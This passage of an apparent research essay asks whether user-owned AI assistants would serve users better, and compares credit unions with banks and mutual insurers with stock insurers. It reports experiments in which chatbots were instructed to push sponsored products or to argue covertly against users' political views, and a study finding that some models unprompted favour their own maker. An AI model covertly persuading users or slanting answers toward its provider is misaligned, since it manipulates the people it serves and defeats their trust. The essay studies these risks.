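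*Just Ask for a Table* reports that users could defeat the sponsored recommendations in the twelve models it tested with a request of about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This defence works only for users who suspect the assistant or habitually ask for comparisons, and most of Salvi's shoppers suspected nothing.

### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

OpenAI, whose chatbot is the largest, says it does none of this. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the first ads to 9 February 2026, though some accounts say January. They went to adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, while the more expensive plans stayed free of ads. OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers, that ads are labeled and kept separate from answers, and that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. It excludes people it believes to be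 under 18 and keeps ads away from health and politics. Free-plan users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly, and by the end of August it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announces picture ads and better tools for measuring whether an ad worked.

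OpenAI chooses each ad in ChatGPT based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what the user might want over several messages, and an auction among advertisers.

Other companies are at different stages of introducing ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveys their official documents. Google shows ads above, below and in some countries inside AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Microsoft separates ads from the answers in Copilot, and Meta's assistant has a shopping mode. Google's Gemini app is likely to follow. In December, Google DeepMind advertised for an engineering director to build Gemini ads that use clues from several messages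 in a chat (Horne, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, 2026; Dosi, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, 2026). Horne adds that Google later made the job title less explicit.

If OpenAI keeps its promise, the closest match in the eBook experiment is the chatbot that put sponsored books first and described them neutrally. That chatbot barely changed what people chose. The match is imperfect because the researchers picked sponsors at random, while OpenAI matches ads to the person, which Salvi and colleagues expect could make promotion more effective. Outsiders must also largely trust OpenAI to keep its promise, though repeated audits could catch a crude breach.

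The commission experiments apply more directly to operators that build a travel or insurance assistant on another company's model. These operators write their own instructions, and OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT doesn't bind them. Legislators have so far focused on advertising, a narrower problem. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards in 2026 and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026).

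### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A provider may also want to change what its users believe. Several experiments had shown that chatbots can be very persuasive, but nearly all paid people to discuss a chosen political topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an assistant can change the political views of people who use it for their own purposes.

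The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and paid them to use it for four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, they instructed one group's assistant to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion, but at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the same assistant without this instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

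The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate includes zero.

This is partly because people seldom gave the assistant a chance to raise basic income, which it did in only 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never come across the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even after these changes, 40% never encountered the subject.

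People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had over twice as many conversations containing persuasive passages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert passages about basic income ran to about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and a passing remark is probably a weak argument. Velez and colleagues had separately confirmed that the same models could change minds about basic income when people discussed it directly.

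Users rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (about 0.13 points on a five-point scale), and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers paid them for at least ten conversations a week, so this is weak evidence of whether they would otherwise have stopped using it.

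This is good evidence against the idea that a company could swing an election by quietly editing its chatbot's instructions. To have a large effect, the company would have to make the chatbot argue openly or raise politics more often, which users and auditors would be more likely to notice. But the experiment covered only one issue, the instruction was deliberately restrained, and the models were not specially trained to persuade. An effect of 1 point, if real, could also decide a close election.

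I would not extend the reassurance to shopping.

Voters seldom ask an assistant about basic income, but the driver in the insurance example asks about insurance just as she is choosing it, so the assistant always has a chance to influence her decision. Even the chatbot that hid its intent shifted eBook choices by 18 points compared with search. Any advantage of a member-owned assistant is therefore likely to be larger for purchases than for politics.

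### Bias that nobody asked for

Wu, Salvi and Velez all wrote the biased instructions themselves. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour their provider without such instructions. They collected 206 unflattering news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 differently worded requests. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourably a company's models discussed its own bad news than other companies' models did, adjusting for how generous each model was in general and how bad each story was.

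On their scale, 0 means no partiality, and 1 would mean that a company's models always excused their maker and always condemned everyone else. xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek 0.08, Anthropic 0.05 and OpenAI 0.04, all clearly above zero. Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no partiality.

The effects are modest, and a user could never detect them from her own conversations. Their cause is unknown. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have trained its models this way on purpose, or by accident, for example by including its employees' writing in the training data. A model might also have developed the tendency by itself. The newest models from the four partial companies were the least partial, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

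None of the seven companies belongs to its users, yet three of them showed no partiality, so investor ownership doesn't always produce this bias. User ownership wouldn't always remove it either, because a cooperative that ran a DeepSeek model would have no reason to protect DeepSeek's reputation, but its assistant might do so anyway. If the cooperative knew about the test, it could choose one of Alibaba's models instead.

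### Writing a group's wishes into a model

The easiest way for a cooperative to give its members the assistant they want is to put their wishes in its standing instructions. Wu and colleagues tested a simple version by telling the flight assistant to act only in the customer's interest. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. Without extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it much less whether the instruction favoured the customer or the company. A good rule could therefore make a cooperative's assistant worse, and the cooperative would need to test the rule on its particular model to find out.

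Training shapes a model more deeply than instructions do. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to let the public write one. About 1,000 Americans, a roughly representative sample, proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals through Polis, an online tool for finding points of agreement. The team turned the rules with broad support into a constitution, trained one model on it, and trained another on Anthropic's own version for comparison.

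About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The model with the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories in a standard test of stereotyping, and did as well as the other model at language and mathematics. The two models had similar political leanings. On contentious subjects, the model with the public constitution tended to reframe the question positively, where the other might refuse. So a group's rules can measurably change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, at least when the group is large and its rules are fairly conventional.

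In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People largely agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI revised some passages and declined to adopt other suggestions. The exercise measured how well the document matched public opinion, but did not compare a model's behaviour before and after the revisions.

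In both cases the company decided what to do with the results. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a "right to AI" and rank such arrangements on a ladder adapted from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 work on citizen participation. On the rung where private companies take in some public feedback, the companies still control training data and model behaviour, and conflicts of interest can persist. They warn that participation without power can turn into "participation-washing". Cooperative members would stand higher on the ladder, since they could replace a board that ignored them.

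These experiments don't show whether that power would produce better answers, because they all varied instructions or rules rather than ownership. In every one, a researcher or a company decided whom the assistant should serve. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* mentions an experiment by Wadi and Ma that comes closer by varying the party a shopping agent works for, but that party still doesn't own the agent. Members of the Inference Cooperative do vote on real policies, but there is no matched group of users without votes to compare them with.

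A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could recruit groups of shoppers and offer every group's assistant the same commissions. Half of the groups would vote on their assistant's instructions and share the money. In the other groups, an outsider would write the instructions and keep the money. Hart and Moore's model suggests that the voting groups would be tempted to steer shoppers toward products that pay commissions mainly when few of their own members shop.

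## Credit unions compared with banks

American credit unions offer much the same loans and accounts as banks, often in the same towns, and both report their finances to the government. Comparing the two is therefore a good way to study the benefits and drawbacks of customer ownership. In March 2026, the 4,250 credit unions with federal deposit insurance had 145.8 million members and $2.48 trillion in assets, according to the *Quarterly Data Summary* (2026) from the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which regulates and insures them.

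Only about one in ten credit unions returns surplus to its members as a cash patronage refund in a given year. Credit unions pay no federal income tax on their surplus, which complicates nearly every comparison with a bank.

### Posted prices

Every quarter, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) publishes average rates for 23 common products in its *Comparison of Average Savings, Deposits and Loan Rates at Credit Unions*. In December 2025, credit unions had better average rates than banks on 21 of the products.

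| Product | Credit unions | Banks | Better for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year certificate of deposit, $10,000 | 2.95% | 2.29% | Credit unions |
| Regular savings account, $2,500 | 0.19% | 0.32% | Banks |
| Interest checking account, $2,500 | 0.15% | 0.20% | Banks |
| Classic credit card | 12.58% | 15.27% | Credit unions |
| 60-month new car loan | 5.44% | 7.41% | Credit unions |
| 36-month unsecured loan | 10.64% | 12.00% | Credit unions |
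| 30-year fixed mortgage | 6.26% | 6.50% | Credit unions |

On a five-year, $30,000 car loan, a credit union borrower would pay about $28 a month less than a bank borrower. Someone with $2,500 in a regular savings account would earn $3.25 a year less at the credit union. That loss is small, but people seldom shop around for regular savings accounts.

Credit unions do not always offer lower mortgage rates than banks. In the same NCUA series, the rate on a 30-year mortgage in March 2022 was 3.91% at banks and 4.04% at credit unions. By June 2023 the credit union rate was 0.04 percentage points lower than the bank rate, and by December 2025 it was 0.24 points lower.

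Averages like these can't show that ownership causes the difference. They are advertised rates, and what a borrower pays depends on her credit record. The two kinds of lender may also attract different people, and a bank's credit card may carry rewards that a plain credit union card lacks. Federal credit unions may not charge more than 18% on a loan, a ceiling that NCUA (2026) has extended to September 2027. A lender that can't charge 25% may turn away customers a bank would accept at that rate, and its average will then look low even if it charges everyone else the same as the bank does.

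In 2020 the regulator's chief economist checked one of these explanations. Credit union mortgages typically carried rates 9 to 14 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower than other lenders'. NCUA reported that borrowers' credit scores, debts and down payments were too similar to explain the gap. The comparison leaves out anything else lenders know about borrowers.

### The same borrower at a different lender

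*Consumer Finance Outcomes of Banking with Credit Unions* (Shahidinejad, 2024) is the most careful attempt to separate the lender's effect from differences between borrowers. Shahidinejad used a tenth of the records held by TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus. These records show whether people pay their debts, but not who made their mortgages. A public mortgage database identifies the lender, so he linked the two sources wherever a loan's year, neighbourhood and amount to the nearest thousand dollars matched uniquely. This left about 2.3 million mortgages from 2004 to 2017.

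Credit records don't include interest rates either, but they do show the balance every month, and the speed at which a balance falls reveals the rate. If *r* is the monthly rate, the balances at two dates are related by

balance at date 1 ÷ balance at date 2 = [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*₁] ÷ [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*₂]

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of monthly payments left at each date. Only one value of *r* fits. A 30-year loan of $200,000 falls to about $197,050 after a year at 5%, but only to about $197,540 at 6%, because more of each early payment goes on interest. The method gave a usable rate for 67% of the mortgages, and its monthly averages closely tracked the published market rate.

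Shahidinejad then compared credit unions with small banks, defined as banks at most slightly larger than the largest credit union. Credit union borrowers paid 18.9 basis points less. The gap shrank to 10.7 basis points after he accounted for credit score, neighbourhood, loan size and similar factors, so some of the raw difference came from who the borrowers were and what they borrowed.

Borrowers might still differ in ways that no record shows. Credit scores were already rising faster among future credit union borrowers before they took out their mortgages, which suggests that they did. Shahidinejad therefore used an instrument, something that pushes people towards one choice without otherwise affecting the result. His was the share of nearby branches that belong to credit unions, with closer branches counting for more:

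credit union density = sum of 1/distance for credit union branches ÷ sum of 1/distance for all branches

Credit union density is the credit union share of nearby branches, with each branch weighted by the inverse of its distance. For a home with bank branches 1 km and 4 km away, the density is 0.5 ÷ 1.75, or 0.29, if the nearest credit union is 2 km away, and 0.09 if it is 8 km away. People borrow from credit unions noticeably more often where the density is higher.

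The method depends on two assumptions that nobody can test directly. The first is that people don't choose where to live for reasons related to both credit union branches and their own creditworthiness. The second is that branches affect a borrower's rate only by leading her to a credit union. Shahidinejad supports the first by showing that the known characteristics of borrowers and neighbourhoods predict branch density less well than they predict the choice of lender. The second is more doubtful, since a nearby credit union may also make the local bank cut its rates.

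With the instrument, the gap grew to 29.5 basis points, worth about $1,190 in today's money on a $200,000 mortgage held for seven years. This figure applies only to the roughly one in ten borrowers whose choice depended on which branches were nearby. They probably compare few lenders, so they gain most from having a cheap one close by. The 10.7-point figure describes borrowers in general, but it was estimated without the instrument's protection.

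Credit unions' advantage over the largest banks is much less certain. After adjustment, credit unions were 4.6 basis points cheaper, well within the margin of error, and the instrumental-variable estimate was too imprecise to support a conclusion. An AI cooperative would compete with some of the largest companies in the world, so the clearer result against small banks may overstate its prospects.

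### Late payments

Three years after taking out a mortgage, 0.7% of credit union borrowers were at least 90 days behind, compared with 1.4% at small banks and 1.6% at large ones. About one in 40 credit union borrowers had a bankruptcy on record, compared with one in 34 bank borrowers. Shahidinejad's instrumental-variable estimates also suggested lower rates at credit unions than at small banks, though with wider margins of error. The results for large banks were mixed.

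Credit unions seem to differ from banks in several ways. They vary their rates less with the borrower's credit score, so people with weaker records save the most. They sell about 30% of their mortgages to other investors within the year, compared with 60% at small banks, and a lender that keeps a loan has more reason to care whether the borrower can repay it. They are also more lenient when borrowers stop paying. Among mortgages that fell 90 days behind, credit unions postponed or reduced payments on 4.1%, compared with 3.4% at small banks. Foreclosure, debt collection or a similar outcome followed for 28% of these mortgages at credit unions and 32% at small banks.

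Managers' pay may be part of the reason. Van Rijn, Zeng and Hueth argue in *Do credit unions have distinct objectives?* that credit unions give their executives weaker incentives to pursue profit. A bonus tied to profit would reward managers for the behaviour that customer ownership is meant to prevent.

In *Credit Unions and Low-Income Areas*, Wilkinson (2025) studied credit cards and small loans in poorer areas. She matched people who opened an account at a credit union with people of similar credit history who opened one elsewhere at about the same time. Among those with weak credit scores, credit union customers later had a share of accounts in arrears 4.2 percentage points lower, from a starting level near 10%. The finding depends partly on her decision to exclude the first 21 months of each new card, when many banks charge no interest. Among people with no credit history, credit union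 customers had lower arrears on cards but higher arrears on small loans, a result Wilkinson doubts.

### Who pays for the better rates

A credit union could offer better rates because it has lower operating costs, because it takes no profit or because taxpayers subsidize it. In *Who Consumes the Credit Union Subsidies?*, DeYoung, Goddard and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much each explanation contributes. They used data on 2,580 small banks from 2005 to 2017 to estimate how much profit a bank should make given its local prices, capital and buildings. They then calculated how far each credit union's profit fell below that estimate, and paired the credit union with a nearby bank of similar size. The two institutions in each of the 1,024 pairs were on average 54 miles apart and differed in size by about 8%.

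Credit unions' shortfall was 75 basis points of assets larger than that of their paired banks, or $75 a year for every $10,000 of assets. About $71 of this came from taking in more deposits and providing more services to depositors than a profit-seeking bank would, not from poor management. Extra lending narrowed the gap by about $1. The remaining $5.60 was inefficiency, almost all of it because credit unions held fewer investments than a bank would have.

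That $5.60 is the closest available figure to a measured cost of user ownership. With about $17,000 of assets per member, it comes to roughly $10 per member a year. In the invented table of ownership costs for an AI assistant, user ownership is assumed to cost $15 a year more than investor ownership, which is roughly right by this measure. The estimate leaves out the hours that volunteers and voters give. It also covers only institutions that survived all 13 years, under a regulator that limits how badly managers can behave.

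DeYoung and colleagues then worked out where a credit union finds $75 to give up. Their figures imply roughly these accounts for each $10,000 of assets:

| Use of the year's profit | Bank | Credit union |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | $41 | $0 |
| Dividends to shareholders | $36 | $0 |
| Kept as reserves | $31 | $33 |
| Profit before tax | $108 | $33 |

The tax exemption accounts for $41 of the $75 gap, or 55%, and the absence of shareholders accounts for the rest. The tax figure is what remains of the gap after subtracting dividends and the small difference in reserves, so any error in the estimated gap changes it by the same amount. DeYoung and colleagues call both parts subsidies. The term fits the first, but taxpayers don't pay for the second. Credit unions can do without dividends because earlier members left part of the surplus in reserves.

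DeYoung and colleagues conclude that over 90% of the gap goes to members as higher interest on deposits, with little benefit to borrowers. The published version, *Who consumes the credit union subsidies?* (Goddard, McKillop and Wilson, 2023), puts the share of the tax exemption that reaches members this way at about 90%. Depositors plausibly gain more than borrowers, but the percentage is less reliable. To reach it, DeYoung and colleagues revalued the gap at the prices that credit unions actually paid and charged, which raised it to about 7.4% of assets a year. Credit unions paid depositors far less than that above what banks would pay. The largest premium in the posted rates from 2003 to 2016 was 0.69 percentage points, on certificates. DeYoung and colleagues warn that the two measures aren't comparable in size, because theirs multiplies the rate difference by an estimate of inefficiency.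 The 90% is therefore better evidence about which members benefit than about how many dollars they receive.

### Do borrowers benefit?

Shahidinejad found cheaper loans at credit unions, while DeYoung and colleagues found almost no benefit to borrowers. Part of the difference comes from what they measured. Shahidinejad compared similar mortgages, whereas DeYoung and colleagues divided each lender's interest income by its total loans, which mixes cheap mortgages with expensive car loans.

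A lender's average loan rate depends on its mix of loans as well as what it charges for each type. Suppose a credit union lends half its money as mortgages at 4.0% and half as car loans at 5.5%, while a bank lends three-quarters as mortgages at 4.3% and a quarter as car loans at 6.1%. Both average 4.75%, though the bank charges more for each type of loan. DeYoung and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis after allowing for the amount of business and property lending, so the mix of loans is unlikely to fully explain their findings.

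The small size of the discount explains more. A mortgage discount of 10.7 basis points matters to a household, but mortgages are about half of credit unions' lending, and lending is about 70% of their assets. Spread over all assets, the discount is less than 4 basis points, which an estimate built around a gap of 75 basis points could easily miss.

The two studies' findings also overlap more than their summaries suggest. DeYoung and colleagues found that credit unions charged one to two percentage points less than banks on car loans and unsecured loans, while mortgage rates were similar because lenders compete for mortgages nationally. Shahidinejad found that credit unions charged 46 basis points less on car loans, after adjusting for the borrower and using the same instrument. Car buyers probably get a better deal from a credit union, while mortgage borrowers get a small discount that shrank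 after 2011.

In DeYoung and colleagues' pairs, credit unions wrote off 0.84% of their loans a year and banks wrote off 0.50%, which conflicts with Shahidinejad's finding that credit union borrowers fell behind less often. Loan mix could again explain the conflict, because car loans and unsecured loans go bad more often than mortgages.

### Lending in the Great Recession

The advantage was largest around the financial crisis. Before 2009, banks charged high rates on as many as one mortgage in four, and credit unions largely did not. In *Banking on the Firm Objective*, Cororaton found that after the crisis began, credit unions increased their lending faster than banks did, and could do so because they were willing to give up profit. An investor-owned bank would need a reason to give up profit that would otherwise go to its owners, while a credit union's owners include the people who want the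 loans.

Maskara and Neymotin found that credit unions were no more likely than other lenders to give a home equity credit line to households short of money during the financial crisis. Ramcharan and colleagues found that some credit unions cut their lending after corporate credit unions, the large wholesale institutions that served them, lost money on investments. User ownership gave managers a reason to keep lending, but their ability to do so still depended on the finances of those institutions. An AI cooperative that rents its models and servers would be similarly exposed to problems at its suppliers.

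### Pressure on nearby banks

People who never join a credit union may benefit from one. Tokle and Tokle (2000) and Feinberg (2001) found signs that banks match the rates of credit unions in the same area. If so, comparing banks and credit unions within one town understates the benefit of credit unions, because the banks' rates already reflect that competition.

The same effect could inflate Shahidinejad's larger estimate. After adjustments, about five more borrowers in every hundred use a credit union in a neighbourhood with many credit union branches (the upper quartile of density) than in one with few (the lower quartile). If each of those five saves 29.5 basis points, the neighbourhood's average rate is about 1.5 basis points lower. But if the extra competition also led local banks to cut their mortgage rates by a single basis point, that cut alone would produce about half of the 1.5,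 because most borrowers still use those banks. The method would wrongly attribute that half to the choice of lender. The plain adjusted figure of 10.7 basis points avoids this problem.

Banks also respond to competition in ways other than cutting prices. *The Effects of Competition in Consumer Credit Market* (Gissler, Ramcharan and Yu, 2019) found that greater competition led banks to specialise more in lending to businesses they knew well, and that the surviving banks were more profitable. Non-bank lenders lent to riskier people, who defaulted more often. Competition from a member-owned firm could therefore make it easier for some consumers to take on debt they can't repay.

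The price gap between banks and credit unions also appears to help divide borrowers by risk. In *Non-Profit Competition in Lending Markets*, Shahidinejad, Stillerman and van Rijn found evidence of this in car loans by studying bank mergers, which change local competition for reasons that usually have little to do with any one borrower. According to slides presented by Stillerman, default rates rose among the banks' borrowers and fell among the credit unions', mainly because existing borrowers changed lender. A credit union's low default rate may therefore partly reflect safer borrowers who moved to it for the price, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of its gentler treatment.

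### The members

Congress justifies credit unions' tax exemption by their mission to serve people "of modest means". The surveys that DeYoung and colleagues collect suggest that members are better off than that. A 2006 study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that 31% of credit union members had low or moderate incomes, compared with 41% of bank customers. A 2015 survey by the credit unions' own trade association found that 76% of members owned their homes, compared with 52% of non-members. Another study found that credit unions rejected mortgage applications in poorer neighbourhoods twice as often as small banks did.

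Shahidinejad's loan data are more favorable to credit unions. Their mortgage borrowers had an average income of $96,000, compared with $103,000 at small banks and $113,000 at large ones. But credit unions made relatively few of the loans in the very poorest areas, and he found no sign that they gave mortgages to people whom banks would have refused. Credit unions don't have to report their members' incomes, so it is hard to settle whether they serve poorer people than banks do. Hodge, in *After 90 Years, It Is Time to Wean Credit Unions*, argues that their tax exemption has outlived its purpose, and notes that credit unions' assets have more than doubled in a decade while their number has fallen by 30%.

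This fits Heath's view that cooperatives mainly benefit their owners. Savers who can afford a $10,000 certificate gain most from high deposit rates, and the taxpayers who help pay for those rates include people with no savings.

Membership has also become much more varied. Credit unions once served a single parish, factory or profession. A 1998 law let them combine several occupations or admit everyone in an area, and more than a thousand chose to admit everyone in an area, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Structure Matters* (2026). The average credit union grew from 4,500 members in 1991 to 24,100 in 2021, and its returns rose without greater risk. Hansmann's theory predicts that a more mixed membership makes collective decisions more costly, but there is little sign of that in these results. Returns are an incomplete test, however, because they would not show whether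 a board had stopped listening to some members. An older study by Frame, Karels and McClatchey did find that credit unions that admitted members by place of residence had higher costs than mutual savings institutions, which are also member-owned, and that part of the credit unions' tax benefit never reached members.

### When members were ill served

Navy Federal is the largest credit union, and its members are military personnel, veterans and their families. In November 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to refund $80 million to members and pay a $15 million penalty over overdraft fees. The Bureau found that between 2017 and 2022 Navy Federal had charged people overdraft fees even though their accounts had shown enough money when they used their cards. Other payments had reduced the balance by the time the purchases went through. The Bureau ended the order early,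 in July 2025, after a change of leadership, without finding that the fees had been fair.

The Bureau had already ordered Navy Federal to pay $28.5 million in 2016 for making false threats to members who were behind on their debts and cutting off their online access to their accounts. Another large credit union, VyStar in Florida, paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 because its failed switch to a new online banking system had locked members out of basic services for weeks or longer.

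Investor-owned banks have paid far larger penalties for similar conduct. Three cases can't establish how common the conduct is, but they show that customer ownership doesn't prevent it.

Overdraft fees are much like the pooled commission in the insurance example. Members who run short pay the fee, and the income goes into a surplus that benefits all members, including the majority who never overdraw. A self-interested majority would have no reason to object, even if it read the accounts. The members who pay also have trouble seeing the problem, because whether a purchase counts as an overdraft depends on the order in which a computer processes payments. An AI cooperative would face the same temptation wherever a few members' purchases could pay for everyone else's subscriptions.

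### Credit unions that became banks

If member ownership affects prices, they should change when a credit union gives it up. A few dozen credit unions have become savings banks. The index to the regulator's price tables, NCUA's *Credit Union Bank Rates*, lists their average rates as a separate category.

*Credit Union to Mutual Conversion: Do Interest Rates Diverge?* (Heinrich and Kashian, 2008) compares credit unions that became mutual banks with credit unions that did not convert and with other banks. The comparison resembles a natural experiment because the converts changed their legal form while their products stayed much the same.

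Credit unions that convert to banks choose to do so, and they may differ from those that don't. Managers who want to grow quickly, lend more to businesses or eventually sell shares are the most likely to propose conversion, and their institutions may already have been charging more. A convincing test would follow the same institutions before and after conversion and compare them with credit unions that considered converting but didn't. An institution that converts also starts paying income tax, is no longer bound by the limits on whom credit unions may serve, and gains a way to sell shares. Any of these changes could affect its prices.

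If a credit union became a bank and stayed cheaper than other banks, the reason would also be unclear. Its prices could reflect habits, borrowers and staff left over from its years as a credit union, or it could be a type of lender that would have been cheap under any owner.

### The advantage without the tax exemption

An AI cooperative could not count on the credit unions' tax exemption, so the useful figure is how much of their advantage over banks would remain without it. DeYoung and colleagues' accounts suggest less than half, $34 of the $75 for every $10,000 of assets. But the other $41 is the tax a bank pays on its own profit. A credit union makes much less profit because it has already given most of the money to its members through better rates, so it would owe less tax.

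| How to value the exemption | Yearly value per $10,000 of assets | What is left of the $75 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax paid by a comparable bank, 2005 to 2017 | $41 | $34 |
| Official estimates of lost tax revenue, 2017 and 2020 | About $10 to $20 | About $55 to $65 |
| A 21% tax on what a credit union needs to keep | $9 | $66 |

The second row shows Congress's estimates, which run from just over $2 billion to $2.9 billion a year, divided by credit unions' total assets around that time. The third assumes that a credit union still wants to add $33 to its reserves, so at today's federal rate of 21% it would have to earn about $42 before tax. If Congress ended the exemption and credit unions kept passing their surplus to members through prices, the lower values would be a better guide to what members would lose. A cooperative that kept a large surplus to pay for growth would owe much more tax.

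The effect on each product would depend on whether borrowers or savers bore the tax. If credit unions recovered the $9 entirely from borrowers, loan rates would rise by about 13 basis points. That would eliminate the adjusted mortgage discount of 10.7 basis points and reduce the car loan discount from 46 to about 33. If they recovered it entirely from savers, deposit rates would fall by about 12 basis points, and most of the 66-basis-point premium on a one-year certificate would remain.

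The larger remaining advantage comes from having no shareholders to pay, and it depends on reserves that took decades to build, which a new cooperative lacks. If a new cooperative had to pay lenders or outside investors as much as bank shareholders receive, the $36 would go to them, and by DeYoung and colleagues' figures almost nothing would be left for better prices. The difference in conduct, such as gentler treatment of borrowers who fall behind on payments, might survive, but that also costs money. Mutual insurers are a cleaner comparison in one respect, because American mutuals pay federal income tax much as their shareholder-owned rivals do.

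## Mutual insurers compared with shareholder-owned insurers

A driver may pay premiums for ten years before she has a serious accident and learns whether her insurer settles claims promptly or looks for reasons to refuse them. Even then, she sees only her own claim and can't tell whether another insurer would have paid more. Someone who follows an AI assistant's advice also learns late, if ever, whether it was good. If customer ownership protects people when quality is hard to judge, the effect should appear in insurance.

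American mutual insurers collected about 42% of the country's premiums for property and casualty insurance (cover for homes, cars and businesses) in 2018, according to *The Mutual Factor* (2019), a report from NAMIC, the mutuals' own trade association. State Farm, the biggest insurer in that market, is a mutual. The evidence for credit unions is clearest when they are compared with small banks, so mutual insurers are a better guide to how a customer-owned firm behaves when it is as big as its rivals.

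### What a mutual's premium buys

At a shareholder-owned insurer, customers pay for cover and shareholders provide the extra money that protects those customers if claims are unexpectedly high. A mutual has no shareholders, so a member's premium buys both cover and a stake in the company. Braun, Schmeiser and Rymaszewski (2015), in *Stock vs. mutual insurers*, priced the two parts separately, using methods developed for financial options.

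Suppose a customer's claims will cost $500 on average. The insurer might run out of money before paying her, and that risk lowers the value of her policy by $5, so a fair price for the cover is $495. To keep the risk this low, the insurer needs $700 for each customer.

| Per customer | Shareholder-owned insurer | Mutual insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays for cover | $495 | $495 |
| Shareholders pay for ownership | $205 | $0 |
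| Customer pays for ownership | $0 | $205 |
| Money available for claims | $700 | $700 |

A shareholder can sell her $205 stake at any time, but a member of a mutual can't. She gets money out only if the mutual refunds some of its surplus, or if it closes or converts into a shareholder-owned company. The share of her stake that she can expect to recover is

share recovered = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

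where *p* is the chance that the mutual closes or converts, and *r* is the part of the surplus that it refunds otherwise. If *p* is 10% and *r* is 30%, the share is 37%, and the $205 stake is worth about $76 to her. She would pay at most $571 for cover and ownership together, which leaves the mutual $129 short. Someone else has to supply that money, such as a founder or earlier members who left surplus in reserve.

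A mutual that charges the same as a shareholder-owned rival should therefore hold less capital, and Braun and colleagues find the same result in a numerical version of their model. Some mutuals can partly make up for having less capital by charging members extra after a bad year.

German motor insurance doesn't fit this prediction. An earlier version of the analysis covered 99 shareholder-owned insurers and 14 mutuals from 2000 to 2006. The mutuals held more capital (28% of their assets, compared with 22%) and charged less for compulsory liability cover (€207 a year, compared with €265). Braun and colleagues conclude that shareholder-owned insurers overcharge relative to mutuals and suspect large transfers of wealth between the groups involved. In *Stock vs. Mutual Insurers* they call the pattern "not compatible with full competition in insurance markets".

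On this reading, customers of shareholder-owned insurers overpay and shareholders gain, but earlier members of the mutuals may have overpaid instead. The model covers a single period and assumes that an insurer's owners put in all the money at the start, whereas a real mutual begins each year with reserves from members who may have left decades ago. Those reserves can give today's members a well-funded insurer at a low price even if shareholder-owned insurers don't overcharge their customers.

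The price comparison is also less certain than the conclusion suggests. Under the earlier version's preferred statistical method, shareholder-owned insurers' premiums were an estimated €4 lower than mutuals' after adjusting for claims, costs, capital and size. The margin of error was about €165 either way, so the result is consistent with mutuals charging the same, much more or much less. A second method gave an estimate that shareholder-owned insurers charged €34 more, but statisticians have shown that this method understates the uncertainty of its estimates.

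### Cheaper insurance or cheaper customers

In *Profitability and Growth in Motor Insurance Business*, Maichel-Guggemoos and Wagner studied nearly the whole German motor market from 2002 to 2014 and found clearer differences. They adjusted for each insurer's size, growth, product range and use of direct sales.

| Mutuals compared with shareholder-owned insurers, per contract | Liability cover | Cover for the driver's own car |
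|---|---|---|
| Premium, allowing for last year's claims | €40 lower | €13 lower |
| Claims | €50 lower | €36 lower |
| Operating expenses | €20 lower | €21 lower |

The premium row understates the full price gap because it compares insurers that had similar claims the year before. In the liability figures, each euro of last year's claims added about 60 cents to this year's premium, so claims that are €50 lower would reduce the premium by roughly another €30. That brings the gap to about €70, the same as the mutuals' combined saving on claims and expenses. For drivers' own cars, a similar calculation gives a price gap of about €45 and a cost saving of about €56.

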